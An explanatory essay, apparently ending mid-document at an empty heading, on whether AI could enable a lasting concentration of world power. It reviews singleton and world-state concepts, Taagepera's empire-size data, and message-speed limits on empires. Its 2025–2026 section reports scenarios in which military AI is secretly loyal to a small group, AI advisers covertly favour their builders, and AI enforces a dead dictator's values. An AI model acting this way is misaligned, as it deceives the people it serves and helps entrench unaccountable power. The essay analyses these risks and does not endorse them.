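# Concentration of Power through Advanced AI: Whether One Dominant Power Would Last, and How Communication Technology Shaped the Size of Empires

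## What a single dominant power would be, and the argument from history

Since the early 2000s, writers on the long-term effects of artificial intelligence have asked whether the technology could make one government, company or AI system dominant over everyone else, and whether that dominance would last. The second question matters at least as much as the first, because if nobody could catch up, the dominant party would keep making the major decisions for as long as its lead held. A lead that rivals closed within ten years would be one more episode in the competition between great powers.

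Part of the case for expecting a lasting dominant power comes from history. Over several thousand years, polities (self-governing political units, from villages and tribes to empires) have on the whole become larger, while people learned to write, to print and to send messages by wire. If better communication let rulers govern more land and more people, and if AI is another such improvement, then the next step may be a polity that covers the planet. This argument depends on what dominance means and on several claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

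### Unipolarity, hegemony, world state, singleton

Political scientists and philosophers use four terms here, which differ mainly in how much freedom everyone else keeps.

A unipolar world is the form of dominance that leaves other states the most independence. In *Unrest Assured*, an article from the winter of 2011–12, Monteiro describes it as a world with many legally equal states, no authority above them, and only one great power. His example is the United States after the Soviet collapse, which then accounted for close to half of the world's military spending. Even so, it could not dictate to everyone. Monteiro classes every other nuclear-armed state, including North Korea, as a "major power" because each has a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war.

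In Monteiro's usage, a state is a hegemon when it can control the external behaviour of all other states. Napoleonic France was a candidate for that position on the European continent, though it was no match for Britain at sea. A world state would go further and end the independence of all other states. Wendt's *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) defines it as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. No such state has existed, but people have imagined one for centuries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes the poet Dante's proposal for a universal monarch above all kings. The monarch would possess everything and so have nothing left to covet. The kings would keep their kingdoms, and he would be the final judge of disputes between them.

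The fourth term, "singleton", is the broadest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed it from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) applies it to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

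Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine (one far beyond human ability), provided no other entity could threaten the machine or thwart its plans. Two other forms need no government. In one, all sufficiently advanced cultures come to hold the same basic values, and those values and the people who hold them together function as a single agency. In the other, a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another spreads until it is universal. Once enough people have adopted the code and can detect and punish those who break it, outsiders gain by joining. If the code is also detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the world, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton.

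A singleton need not run everything. Bostrom's definition allows for one that contains many independent agents with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does, and for a machine that enforces a few background conditions and otherwise goes almost unnoticed. He groups these arrangements together because all of them could solve coordination problems that a world of independent powers may not be able to, such as arms races and a destructive scramble for resources in space. But because a singleton has no neighbours, a bad one would not face the pressures that can correct a stagnating state today: others may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, and better-run societies offer a model for reform.

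A singleton's durability is partly a matter of definition, because an agency that can prevent every threat to its supremacy will not fall to revolt or attack while it keeps that ability. Whether any real government, company or machine could acquire that ability, and then keep it, remains an open question.

### The argument in steps

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. One of his reasons is the trend he sees in history from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and then to multinational organisations, regional alliances and institutions of global governance. He writes that extrapolating this trend points to a singleton. He names surveillance, communication and AI among the technologies that might help create one.

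Technology also plays a part in Wendt's argument. He notes that Kant rejected a world state partly because eighteenth-century technology made one impossible. Following the political scientist Daniel Deudney, Wendt holds that technological changes over the past century have made war far more damaging and allowed people to organise much larger states. He guesses that a world state will emerge within a hundred years, but his argument does not depend on that date.

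Laid out as premises, the argument from history runs as follows:

1. Polities have grown as technology improved.
2. They grew because people became better at communicating and at handling information.
3. AI improves both.
4. AI will therefore push the world towards one centre.

People often add to these four claims that such a centre would be stable once it existed, but this does not follow from them. Bostrom says cautiously that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges.

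Estimates of the land and population that the largest polities held at successive dates would test premise 1 only if they measure what the premise is about. Territorial concentration is the share of the world's land or people that a few polities hold. Administrative centralisation is the extent to which a polity's centre decides what happens inside it. A polity can easily have one without the other. Dante's monarch would hold the whole Earth and leave kings to run most of it, whereas the ruler of a small city might fix the price of bread and appoint every magistrate. An empire's growth therefore doesn't prove that its centre is gaining control over what happens inside it, and better communication could well strengthen a capital's control over its existing provinces without adding new ones.

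Another difficulty with Bostrom's sequence is that its later steps differ in kind from the earlier ones. A city-state loses its independence when a nation state absorbs it, while a member of a regional alliance keeps its own government and can usually leave. If we count independent polities rather than layers of organisation, the trend might slow or stop at the level of the state.

Premise 2 is a causal claim, so a correlation between better communication and larger polities is not enough to support it. Larger harvests, better weapons and faster transport could also have enlarged polities. Before the telegraph, a long message seldom travelled faster than the person or animal carrying it, so for most of history the effects of communication are hard to separate from those of transport. The most informative cases would be those in which messages sped up but armies did not. In Wendt's own theory,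 the main drivers of a world state are the growing destructiveness of war and the struggle of people and groups for recognition by others. These could produce a world state even if better communication contributed little.

Kant objected to world government on the grounds that laws "progressively lose their impact as the government increases its range", in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. If this happens because orders and reports travel slowly, technology can solve the problem. But distant officials may also have ends of their own. Economists call this the principal-agent problem: the difficulty of getting someone who acts on your behalf, and knows more than you do, to do what you want. A provincial governor knows how much tax he collected, while the king knows only how much arrived. A faster post would bring the governor's reports sooner, but would not by itself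 show the king whether they were true. Evidence on how past states supervised their officials therefore bears on premise 2 as much as the speed of their couriers does.

The evidence on premise 3 is partly technical. Signals already cross the planet in a fraction of a second, so AI can do little to speed up transmission. Any large gain would have to come from AI reading, comparing and acting on more reports than human staff can manage, reliably enough for a government to depend on the result.

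Premise 4 needs an assumption that the first three do not provide. A technology that helps every capital extend its rule may produce several large powers rather than one. For a single centre to emerge, one power has to gain much more from AI than the others and keep doing so. Diffusion, the spread of a technology from those who had it first to everyone else, makes this harder. Bostrom responds by supposing that an agency with a decisive lead would use it to stop others from catching up. To judge how reasonable that is, one would need to know how long earlier leaders kept a technology to themselves and how far the leading AI developers are ahead of their followers. Bostrom also concedes that some technologies, such as more widely used cryptography, may make it harder to form a singleton that relies on strong central control.

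The claim about stability needs different evidence, on how long dominant powers have lasted, what ended them, and which of those causes AI would remove. The term "stability" also causes confusion, which Monteiro traces to the political scientist Kenneth Waltz. In 1964 Waltz defined the stability of an international system as both its durability and the peacefulness of adjustment within it. He later dropped peace from the definition and called combining the two a mistake. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, restored peace to the definition and argued that American predominance would be both durable and peaceful.

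Monteiro treats durability and peace as separate properties. By his count, the United States was at war in thirteen of the twenty-two years after the Cold War ended, while its predominance continued. His *Theory of Unipolar Politics* later explained how both could be true. Nuclear weapons make a war between the dominant state and a rising challenger ruinous, so predominance can last, provided that the dominant state does not give other major powers a reason to arm by trying to hold back their economic growth. But predominance also leaves weak states without a great-power protector, which makes wars against them or among them easier to start. Durability here therefore means only how long a dominant position lasts. Even if an AI-based power ended wars between great powers, we could infer little from that about how long it would survive.

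### How writers put the worry in 2025 and 2026

More recent work focuses less on territory and more on how many people hold power. In 2025 Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, wrote *Extreme power concentration* for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on which global problems to work on. She is concerned that a handful of people could end up making all the important decisions about the future. Power is not that concentrated now. No country earns more than a quarter of world income, and no company earns as much as one per cent.

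In Hadshar's account, automation is the main force concentrating power. Large projects have so far needed many people, and the organisers had to persuade them that the work was good or at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. A small group with a very large AI workforce could skip this persuasion. Hadshar describes three routes from there to political power and expects them to reinforce one another. Some actors might seize existing institutions, for instance through military AI systems that are secretly loyal to them. Others might grow so rich that institutions no longer constrain them. People who would object might lose the ability to see what is happening, because the AI advisers they rely on favour the companies that built them.

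She illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, whose systems learn to do AI research in 2029. The US government brings all American AI development under one council, and Apex secures three of the council's nine seats and supplies its computers and advisers. By 2035 the American economy has tripled, other nations have stagnated, and executives at Apex and one other firm steer the council through the recommendations their systems write. Other countries still exist, so this is closer to hegemony than to a world state. An interview with 80,000 Hours about the profile opens with a similar outcome, in which American elections continue but a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. In both cases, control can become far more concentrated without any change in borders.

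80,000 Hours gives three reasons such power might last. People whose labour nobody needs cannot strike effectively and have no force with which to rebel. AI systems could go on pursuing a dictator's values after the dictator's death. A single global hegemon would have no outside enemy. These arguments describe mechanisms and have little direct evidence behind them so far, and Hadshar calls several of the routes speculative. She also says power could stay distributed if the self-reinforcing gains from automated AI research prove weak, laggards catch up, regulators respond in time, or would-be usurpers do not trust their own AI systems. She notes that a country trying to outgrow the rest of the world would have to start with more than half of world output, give up gains from trade and coordinate hard to prevent diffusion.

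In 2026 Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, proposed a definition in three parts. AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power; they use it to severely disempower a majority of people; and the disempowerment becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Permanence is thus built into the concept, much as it is for Bostrom. Their account of entrenchment begins with a version of the principal-agent problem. Heads of state have always depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn on them, and loyal AI systems might make this coalition unnecessary. (Whether the systems would in fact be loyal is a further question.)

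Their concept differs from all four older terms. Three governments that each used AI to rule a population with no leverage could together satisfy the definition, even though no single power would be dominant. A democratic world republic would be a singleton but would not satisfy it.

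## How far political power has been concentrated over five thousand years

Most quantitative evidence on the growth of polities comes from the political scientist Rein Taagepera, who spent decades measuring empires on maps. *Size and Duration of Empires* (1978) plotted area against time for more than 100 empires and states. Taagepera traced most of the outlines from historical atlases of the 1950s and 1960s, using a planimeter, an instrument that measures the area inside an irregular line. He told readers to expect an error of about 10 per cent in every figure.

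Taagepera measured empires by area, reasoning that a large empire without power would soon stop being large. Power itself would have been a better measure, but he thought any rating of it for past empires would be pure guesswork, and that population figures were not much better.

Because borders were vague, he had to set rules for which territories to count. His tables include a territory in an empire from when it began paying tribute without interruption until its growing autonomy first became noticeable. Where the claims of kings and vassals overlapped, as in medieval France, he gave the benefit of the doubt to the larger or more durable entity. The figures therefore show who held a territory, but little about how much the holder could get done there.

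### Weighing polities instead of counting them

A plain count of polities gives Russia and Monaco the same weight. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, avoided this by using an "effective number", a measure that political scientists already applied to party systems. One squares each polity's share s of the total, adds up the squares and divides one by the sum:

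N = 1/Σs²

In his example, four polities hold 45, 29, 21 and 5 per cent. The squares of these shares are 0.2025, 0.0841, 0.0441 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.333, so N is 3.0. By this measure, the system is as concentrated as a system of three equal polities. Shares of 53, 17, 9, 9, 8, 3 and 1 per cent also give 3.0, so quite different distributions can have the same N.

Squaring the areas means small polities barely affect N, which helps because nobody knows how large most of them were. Taagepera's figures for the 1920s put the British Empire at 35 million square kilometres (Mm²), the Soviet Union at about 22, France at 11.5, the United States at 9.7 and Brazil at 8.5. The Earth has 133 Mm² of dry land outside Antarctica, so those five polities alone yield an N of 9, the value he reports for 1925 and the lowest in his series. Britain contributes about three-fifths of the sum of squares.

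The largest polity of the day can thus do much to determine N. Its area has grown enormously since 3000 BC, with long reversals on the way, as a selection from Taagepera's two lists shows:

| Date | Largest polity | Area (Mm²) | Share of dry land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3000 BC | Upper Egypt | 0.1 | under 0.1% |
| 1450 BC | Egypt | 1.0 | 0.8% |
| 500 BC | Achaemenid Persia | 5.5 | 4% |
| AD 100 | Han China | 6.5 | 5% |
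| AD 750 | Islamic Caliphate | 11 | 8% |
| AD 1200 | Jurchen empire (north China) | 2.3 | 2% |
| AD 1300 | Mongol Empire | 24 | 18% |
| AD 1500 | Ming China | 4.7 | 4% |
| AD 1925 | British Empire | 35 | 26% |
| AD 1995 | Russia | 17 | 13% |

Ming China in 1500 was smaller than the Persian Empire of two thousand years earlier.

### Three jumps in size

Taagepera finds three jumps within this uneven growth: around 3000 BC, around 600 BC, and sometime between AD 1600 and 1800. He links them to the first cities, to officials who could govern at a distance, and to modern technology. *More People and Yet Fewer States* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) attributes all three jumps to faster messages.

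He puts the effective number by area before 3000 BC at up to a million. This rough guess assumes that some 14 million people lived in groups averaging ten, with each group using about 100 square kilometres. Egypt's unification then produced a state of 250,000 square kilometres, about 25 times the size of anything known from the preceding centuries. Over the next 2,400 years, the effective number fell to about 10,000 when empires were strong and rose again when they broke up, at times to more than 100,000.

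The clearest jump came around 600 BC. N never fell below 8,000 before 650 BC and never rose above 1,300 after 500 BC, even when the great empires of the day had collapsed.

Taagepera is less sure of the jump after 1600. N fell no more sharply between the Mongol and British peaks than it had between those of the Caliphate and the Mongols. But earlier breakdowns had sent N back towards 1,000, whereas since 1800 it has stayed below 30, even through the end of the colonial empires and the Soviet collapse. By his reckoning, it would remain below 30 even if Russia lost all its non-Russian republics, Quebec left Canada, Tibet regained independence, and Kashmir and the Sikh region left India. To return to the fragmentation of 1500, the United States, Brazil, Australia, English-speaking Canada and the Russian and Han Chinese heartlands would each have to break into several pieces. This is good evidence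 that large states will last, at least when size is measured by land area.

### Land and people

To describe the whole period, Taagepera fitted exponential curves, which fall by the same percentage every year. With t as the year AD (negative for years BC), he obtained:

- by area, N = 1300·e^(−0.0019t), with r² = 0.90
- by population, N = 31·e^(−0.0008t), with r² = 0.68

The r² is the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for. N halves about every 365 years on the area curve and about every 870 years on the population curve. The data run from about a million down to nine, so even with an r² of 0.90, individual values can differ from the curve by a factor of almost ten in either direction.

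In 1995 the effective number of polities measured by area was 24, and the area curve gives 29. Measured by population it was 15, but the population curve gives 6, so people were spread over far more polities than the curve implies. For AD 100 the population curve gives about 29, when the actual value was around 5. Fitting a steady decline to a series that fell early and then levelled off would produce errors in opposite directions like these.

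Taagepera himself finds that N, measured by population, fell until about AD 100 and has been essentially stationary since, though it came down to about 5 again after 1800 and then rose during the twentieth century. The population series shows the jump of 600 BC but not the one after 1600.

Much of this is due to China. From about 500 BC, any single government that held China's core lands ruled by far the most populous polity on Earth, even if another empire covered more land. Around the year 800, Tang China had some 50 million people, while the Caliphate, which covered much more land, had 34 million. The territory of today's People's Republic contained 37 per cent of humanity in 1800. By 1995 its share had fallen to 21 per cent because populations elsewhere had grown faster.

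Much of the record growth in area came from land where hardly anyone lived. The Mongols took the steppe, Russia took Siberia, and Britain claimed the Australian desert and the Canadian tundra. Taagepera counts Canada and Australia as British until 1945, although both had had their own parliaments and cabinets for decades. Counting them as separate polities raises the effective number for 1925 from 9 to about 14.

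The premise that polities have grown as technology improved therefore holds much better for land than for people. The printing press, the steamship and the telegraph all arrived after AD 100, and none of them produced a lasting rise in the share of humanity that the largest polities hold. Anyone who argues that better communication produces larger polities has to explain this, because governments send orders to people, and governing sparsely populated land takes few orders. The population figures are less reliable than the area figures because they combine uncertain borders with uncertain head counts. But the curve implies that N fell more than fourfold between AD 100 and 1995, and the errors would have to be large and mostly in one direction to hide a fall of that size.

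Taagepera expected a fixed relation between N by area and N by population. Large polities tend to form where people are, so N by population should lie somewhere between 1 and N by area. Lacking other information, he took the geometric mean of those limits, which is the square root of N by area. Taagepera and Nemčok still present this as a law in 2024. It fits fairly well as an average over five millennia, but for 1995 it predicts an N by population of about 5, when the actual figure was 15.

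Neither series measures the predominance that Monteiro and Wohlforth ascribe to the United States, which rests more on wealth and arms than on territory. Economic output is a closer measure. For 1975, Taagepera calculates an effective number of 10 by gross national product, against 14 by population and 21 by area. He considers output estimates for earlier periods highly speculative, so nobody can say whether economic power has become more concentrated over the long run.

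### When the trends would reach a single state

Several authors have extended trends of this kind to the point where only one polity remains. Taagepera reviews three early attempts: Raoul Naroll (1967) studied the sizes of historical empires, Marano (1973) projected the area of the largest one, and the anthropologist Robert Carneiro (1978) used a simple count of political units. In *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004) coded the political integration of 289 archaeological traditions and fitted a quadratic curve to 12,000 years of data. The most recent projections come from two chapters of one book. *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (Taagepera and Nemčok 2024) extends the effective numbers, and *How Top States Have Become Larger* projects the share of the largest state.

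| Author | Trend extended | Date of a single state |
|---|---|---|
| Naroll | sizes of historical empires | even odds by 2200 |
| Carneiro | plain number of political units | about 2300 |
| Marano | area of the largest empire | about 3500 |
| Taagepera | effective number by area | about 3800 |
| Taagepera | effective number by population | about 4300 |
| Peregrine and colleagues | political integration | likely by 5000 |
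| Taagepera and Nemčok | effective number by area | about 3700 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | effective number by population | about 5000 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | largest state's share of land | about 4400 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | largest state's share of people | about 5300 |

Taagepera and Nemčok combine their four estimates into a date of about 4600, more than two thousand years later than Naroll's or Carneiro's. The dates differ partly because they are based on different measures. In Taagepera's work, estimates based on population are always later than those based on land, because concentration by population has risen more slowly.

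The predicted date of a world state also depends on the shape of the curve. In *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, a lecture published in 2005, Carneiro put the number of political units at about half a million in 1500 BC and 193 at the time of speaking. If that number kept falling by the same percentage each year, it would reach one around the year 4350, so his earlier date of 2300 requires the decline to speed up a great deal. Asked after the lecture how long a world state would take, he said hundreds of years, maybe thousands. Taagepera's 1978 article used a logistic curve, which flattens as it nears its ceiling. On that curve, the three largest polities hold 75 per cent of the land by AD 3000, but a single state never emerges.

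Some dates also depend on assumptions about the present. Naroll assumed there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union, which broke up 24 years after he wrote. The population curve's slope is so gentle that even rounding can change the date by centuries. Taagepera gives the yearly rate as 0.0008, but a true value of 0.00085 would put the single state at about 4040, and 0.00075 at about 4580.

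A blog post, *One World Government by 2150*, jokingly illustrates the same weakness. The number of voters in the largest election ever held has doubled about every 30 years for five centuries, and if that trend continued, everyone on Earth would be voting in the same election by 2150. The post calls this method nonsense.

Taagepera and Nemčok repeat that their projections are not predictions, but they conclude that a single world state is highly unlikely much before the year 3000. None of the dates in the table falls within this century. A world government produced by AI by 2100 would be a break with the long trend, comparable to the earlier jumps or larger. Around 600 BC the effective number by area fell roughly thirteenfold, from at least 8,000 to about 600. A proportional drop from 24 would leave about two. However, this comparison makes a world state seem easier to achieve than it would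 be, because the ancient empires grew by absorbing small neighbours, and a modern one would have to absorb states with nuclear weapons.

There are also reasons to doubt that the trend will continue at its old pace. Empires used to set new size records by claiming nearly empty land, but Taagepera points out that none is left outside Antarctica. A state can now grow only by taking land from another state or by merging with one. In a review of the 2024 book, Gleditsch objects that it leaves out the norm against territorial conquest that took hold after 1945. He writes that no large state has grown substantially since then, apart from a few mergers, and he thinks further splits are more likely than large expansions. The number of states has risen. Moriguchi and Sng (2022) note in *The Size of Polities in Historical Political Economy* that the United Nations had 60 members in 1950 and more than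 three times as many within fifty years.

The paper *Global State Formation* treats this increase as an interruption that partly masks the longer trend. It cites the growing size of the leading power, from the Dutch Republic to Britain to the United States, and the rise of international organisations. These organisations, however, leave their members independent, as do the alliances in Bostrom's sequence.

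### How far the data can be trusted

Taagepera's atlases are now more than fifty years old, and historians have changed their minds about some of the empires in them. The ancient historian Sean Manning, who writes the blog Book and Sword, gives examples in *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires*. The most serious example is the Median empire, which Taagepera listed at 3 Mm² in 600 BC, making it the largest of its time. Since the 1980s specialists have looked for archaeological traces of such an empire and found none, and by the 1990s most had concluded that it never existed.

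Without the Medes, the clearest jump in the series comes about half a century later, when Achaemenid Persia becomes the first polity of more than 2 Mm². There is still a jump, because Persia reached at least 5.5 Mm² by 500 BC. Manning's rough estimate of Persia's maximum, based on the areas of the modern countries it covered, is 6.9 Mm², well outside Taagepera's 10 per cent margin. Much of the difficulty in measuring an empire's area is deciding whether a king ruled the deserts between his cities.

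Other lists differ more. Peter Turchin and colleagues revised Taagepera's data in 2006, and Turchin did so again in 2009. In *A Correction on Lists of Empires*, Manning finds that the 2006 revision added four empires that Taagepera had missed: Aksum in the Horn of Africa, Srivijaya in Indonesia, the Western Xia in China and the Marathas in India. He counts at least eleven of Taagepera's areas to which scholars have proposed big changes. Most of the new figures differ from Taagepera's by about half, but one is three times as large and another is only one-seventh as large. The revised lists mostly do not identify the map behind each number, so nobody can check which figure is better.

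Errors of this size make precise comparisons between empires unreliable, but they affect the overall decline in N much less. Because N depends on squared shares, raising the area of a dominant empire by half lowers N by a factor of 2.25 at most, whereas the series falls from hundreds of thousands to a few dozen. The projected dates for a single state are less reliable than the overall decline, since small changes in slope move them by centuries.

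It is harder to say whether one should calculate a single N for the whole planet. In 1200 no ruler in China could have fought or traded with the Incas' ancestors, or even known of them. Taagepera answers that influences did spread, though slowly. Light cavalry, for instance, changed warfare in the Middle East around 600 BC and reached China some 400 years later. He adds that if the exponential curve fits, this vindicates treating the world as a single system. That does not follow, because the global N would also have fallen if empires had grown independently on each continent.

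In *Uneven Political Development*, Chase-Dunn, Inoue and colleagues (2015) call the idea of an ancient global system profoundly misleading. They compare ten fixed world regions in this paper, but in most of their work they group polities into networks whose members fought and allied with one another. Their institute at the University of California, Riverside, publishes the underlying data as *Empire/State Size Data*, which sorts 108 empires into six such networks.

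No empire has come close to holding the world, but there are several cases of near-complete dominance within a region. China, for example, has been united under a single state for more than half of the past two thousand years, and for its subjects that was most of the world they dealt with. Increases in scale often came from outside the leading powers. Of 22 occasions on which the largest polity in a region expanded sharply, Chase-Dunn and colleagues attribute 13 to conquerors from the edges of the older centres.

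### Control inside the borders

Administrative centralisation is harder to measure than territory, and for most of the past five thousand years nobody knows states' total revenue or how much their economies produced. Historians instead compare scattered figures on taxes, officials and local offices.

Imperial China shows how far the two kinds of concentration can diverge. Moriguchi and Sng put the number of ranked officials around 1800 at some 20,000, for a population that may have exceeded 300 million, or one official for every 15,000 people. They loosely compare this with one for every 10,000 in Tsarist Russia and one royal official for every 4,000 in sixteenth-century England, though these counts come from different centuries and probably define an official differently. The Chinese state also collected little tax. Measured in silver, its tax revenue per head in 1750 was 11 per cent of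 England's, and in the early twentieth century it took 2.4 per cent of national income.

Unification could even reduce the number of local governments. In the mid-sixth century, China's three rival regimes had about 2,300 counties between them, the lowest level of formal government. A few decades later, the Sui dynasty had reunited the country and kept only 1,255. In 1820 China still had fewer than 1,400 counties for about 380 million people, or over 270,000 people per county. The counties were close together around Beijing and sparser towards the south, where more of the population lived.

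A government that taxed lightly may have been able to collect more. The historians Rosenthal and Wong, whom Moriguchi and Sng cite, argue that China's rulers kept taxes low because they faced few outside threats. Yet when the Ming dynasty tried to raise taxes to meet a threat from Manchuria, the attempt set off the rebellions that led to the dynasty's downfall.

In the twentieth century, political power was divided among more states, but within rich countries more of it was concentrated in government. Taxes in those countries grew to about a third of national income on average, many times the share the Chinese empire had collected. This measure can overstate how centralized power is, because a federation can collect that much and let its provinces decide how to spend a large part of it.

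## How message speed limits what a capital can rule

Every ruler of distant land once faced the risk that an order would arrive too late to be useful. Taagepera and Nemčok attribute the jumps in the size of polities to faster messages, which reduced this risk.

### From revolt to response

Suppose a province 1,300 km from the capital rebels. A rider who covers 100 km a day brings the news after 13 days, and the ruler takes three days to consult and decide. If loyal troops are stationed near the revolt, a second rider reaches them 13 days later. The order therefore arrives 29 days after the outbreak and is based on a report from the first day. Meanwhile, the rebels can recruit and seize the treasury, and the governor has to act on his own judgement or wait.

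The delay is 2d/v + c, where d is the distance, v is the message speed and c is the deliberation time. Riders four times as fast would cut the delay from 29 days to nine and a half.

Faster news helps much less if the soldiers have to come from the capital. *Largest Communication Distances*, from Seshat, a database of past societies, reports that Habsburg infantry needed 42 days to march the 1,070 km from Vienna to Bucharest, or about 25 km a day. At that pace, troops would need 51 days to cover 1,300 km. They would arrive 67 days after the revolt began if ordinary riders carried the news, and 57 days after it began if the riders were four times as fast. Fast messages are therefore most valuable to a ruler who already has soldiers in the province and a governor he trusts to command them.

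### The reach model

The simplest model of this limit has two quantities. If messages travel v kilometres a day and a ruler can tolerate a one-way delay of t days, his reach r and the area A that he can control are:

- r = v × t
- A = πr² = πv²t²

Because the radius is squared, doubling the speed of messages quadruples the area. Doubling the tolerable delay has the same effect.

Taagepera used this reasoning in 1978 to explain why no empire before about 700 BC held much more than 1.3 million km². A circle of that area has a radius of about 650 km. He estimated that a mounted messenger without relay stations covered at most 100 km a day, and concluded that central control faded once messages took more than a week. Persia's 5 million km² corresponds to a radius of about 1,300 km, twice as far. He attributed this partly to relay stations, but thought the Persians must also have learned to control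 provinces that were more days away, by delegating power that the king could take back.

Taagepera got the week in this calculation by dividing a radius by a speed, not by observation, and the same division gives a delay for an empire of any size. We can test the model only if we know independently how much delay rulers could tolerate, or if that delay turns out to be about the same in many different empires.

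Few empires were circular, either. Egypt's 0.4 Mm² around 2500 BC would fill a circle with a radius of 360 km, but the fort at Buhen, on the southern frontier, was 1,000 to 1,100 km up the Nile from the capital at Memphis, according to Seshat. The British Empire's 23 Mm² in 1850 would fill a circle with a radius of 2,700 km, but the voyage from Plymouth to Wellington, New Zealand, was more than 20,000 km. The model's radius understates the distance that orders had to travel by a factor of about three for Egypt and nearly eight for Britain.

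### Was the limit two weeks?

Marchetti and Ausubel (2013), in *Quantitative Dynamics of Human Empires*, propose that the tolerable delay has been the same throughout history, and that an empire stops growing when its frontier is 14 days from the capital by the fastest available transport. They derive the number from the lunar month. They suppose that women's fertility in early communities followed the moon, so men had to settle their rank order every 28 days. Rulers, on this account, must likewise renew their subordinates' submission once a month, so a round trip can't take longer than 28 days. They call this idea a "daring anthropological leap" and cite no evidence for it, but the 14-day rule could be correct even if the explanation is wrong.

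Their data cover twenty empires, from Achaemenid Persia to the European Union. They plotted each empire's area against time, largely from Taagepera's figures, and fitted a logistic curve. The curve gave the final area, the year of fastest growth, and the time the empire took to grow from 10 to 90 per cent of its final size. Most of the empires took less than a century.

None of these quantities is a travel time, so the curves do not test the two-week rule. Support for the rule comes from remarks about individual empires. Persian couriers, for example, could reach the remotest areas in 15 days, and Inca runners took 14 days between the capital, Cuzco, and the farthest frontier. Marchetti and Ausubel assert that the Roman Empire expanded to the 14-day limit, but they give no route or travel time. They also suggest that the empire split in two because piracy forced officials travelling east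 to leave the sea for a land route that took almost a month. They say this would be easy to verify but do not try to do so.

They also concede many exceptions, and say that six of the seven largest empires in their table (the British, Mongol, Russian, Spanish, Portuguese and French) extended beyond 14 days' travel. They describe the viceroys who ruled distant possessions as a weak and dangerous substitute for direct control. The Spanish Empire nevertheless lasted about three hundred years, whereas the Inca empire, which fit the rule, was less than a century old when the Spaniards destroyed it.

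The Roman, Ottoman and Mughal empires support the rule better. All three stopped growing at between 4.1 and 4.3 Mm², which Marchetti and Ausubel attribute to the speed of horses. A circle of 4.2 Mm² has a radius of about 1,160 km, and someone who covers that distance in 14 days travels 83 km a day. This is much slower than a relay post could go and closer to the pace of one person riding the whole way, which suggests that how fast officials could travel mattered more than how fast letters could.

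Marchetti and Ausubel seem to hold much the same view. They write that controlling an empire requires that its ruler be able to visit monthly, and that radio and telephone alone could not sustain a global one. They argue that the aeroplane made a world empire technically possible because it can reach any place within a day. If they are right, the speed of transport has limited the size of empires, and faster communication without faster travel would not have enlarged them much. They attribute the lack of a world empire after several decades of air travel to the slowness of politics.

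### What relay posts could do

A relay post divides a route into short stages, with a fresh horse or runner waiting at each station, so that the message keeps moving while the people who carry it rest. The Persian Royal Road ran some 2,600 km from Susa, in what is now south-western Iran, to Sardis, near the Aegean coast. It had a station every fourteen miles, and couriers could cover the whole road in a week, or about 370 km a day. (Marchetti and Ausubel also give a speed of 500 km a day for Persian horsemen.)

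The Incas had no horses. Their runners, the *chasquis*, worked in relays day and night and covered 250 km a day, carrying knotted cords and memorised messages. The Mongol post, the *yam*, stretched from Eastern Europe to the Pacific, with stations about a day's ride apart, and its riders regularly covered 200 km a day. Under Kublai Khan, who ruled in the late thirteenth century, it had about 1,400 stations and 50,000 horses. Officials wrote the expected delivery time on the envelope and could fine whoever caused a delay up to a year's salary. Marchetti and Ausubel give no speed for the Roman state post, the *cursus publicus*, but they say that the Inca runners were about as fast on average as Roman horses, which had 90,000 km of paved roads.

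These speeds let us calculate how large each empire would have been if the only limit on its size were that a message had to reach the frontier within 14 days. The actual areas come from Taagepera.

| Relay post | Speed (km a day) | Reach in 14 days (km) | Area of that circle (Mm²) | Actual area (Mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | 370 | 5,200 | 84 | 5.5 |
| Inca | 250 | 3,500 | 38 | 2 |
| Mongol | 200 | 2,800 | 25 | 24 |

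The largest empire had the slowest post. The area the Mongol post could serve matches the empire's actual area almost exactly, but Marchetti and Ausubel consider the Mongol Empire one of those too large to fit their rule. The Persian post could have served an area fifteen times as large as the Persian Empire, so something other than message speed must have stopped Persia's growth first.

The speeds are uncertain. Most are given without a source, and they probably describe urgent messages on the best roads, since Persian couriers took 15 days to reach the remotest provinces, longer than they would have at the Royal Road pace. Even at half the speed, the Persian circle would cover 21 Mm².

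Posts also tended to follow conquest. Marchetti and Ausubel note that Darius I ordered the Royal Road built. He became king in 522 BC, but by Taagepera's figures Persia already held 4.1 million of its eventual 5.5 million km² in 525 BC. (The Greek writer Xenophon credited the relay post to Cyrus, the empire's founder, so some form of it may be older than the road.) Russia held Vladivostok for decades before the Trans-Siberian Railway brought it within two weeks of Moscow. In such cases a large territory gave the ruler a reason to speed up his messages, so fast posts and large empires would be correlated even if the posts had not helped to create the empires. The posts may well have helped to hold empires together afterwards.

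### Runners, riders and engineers

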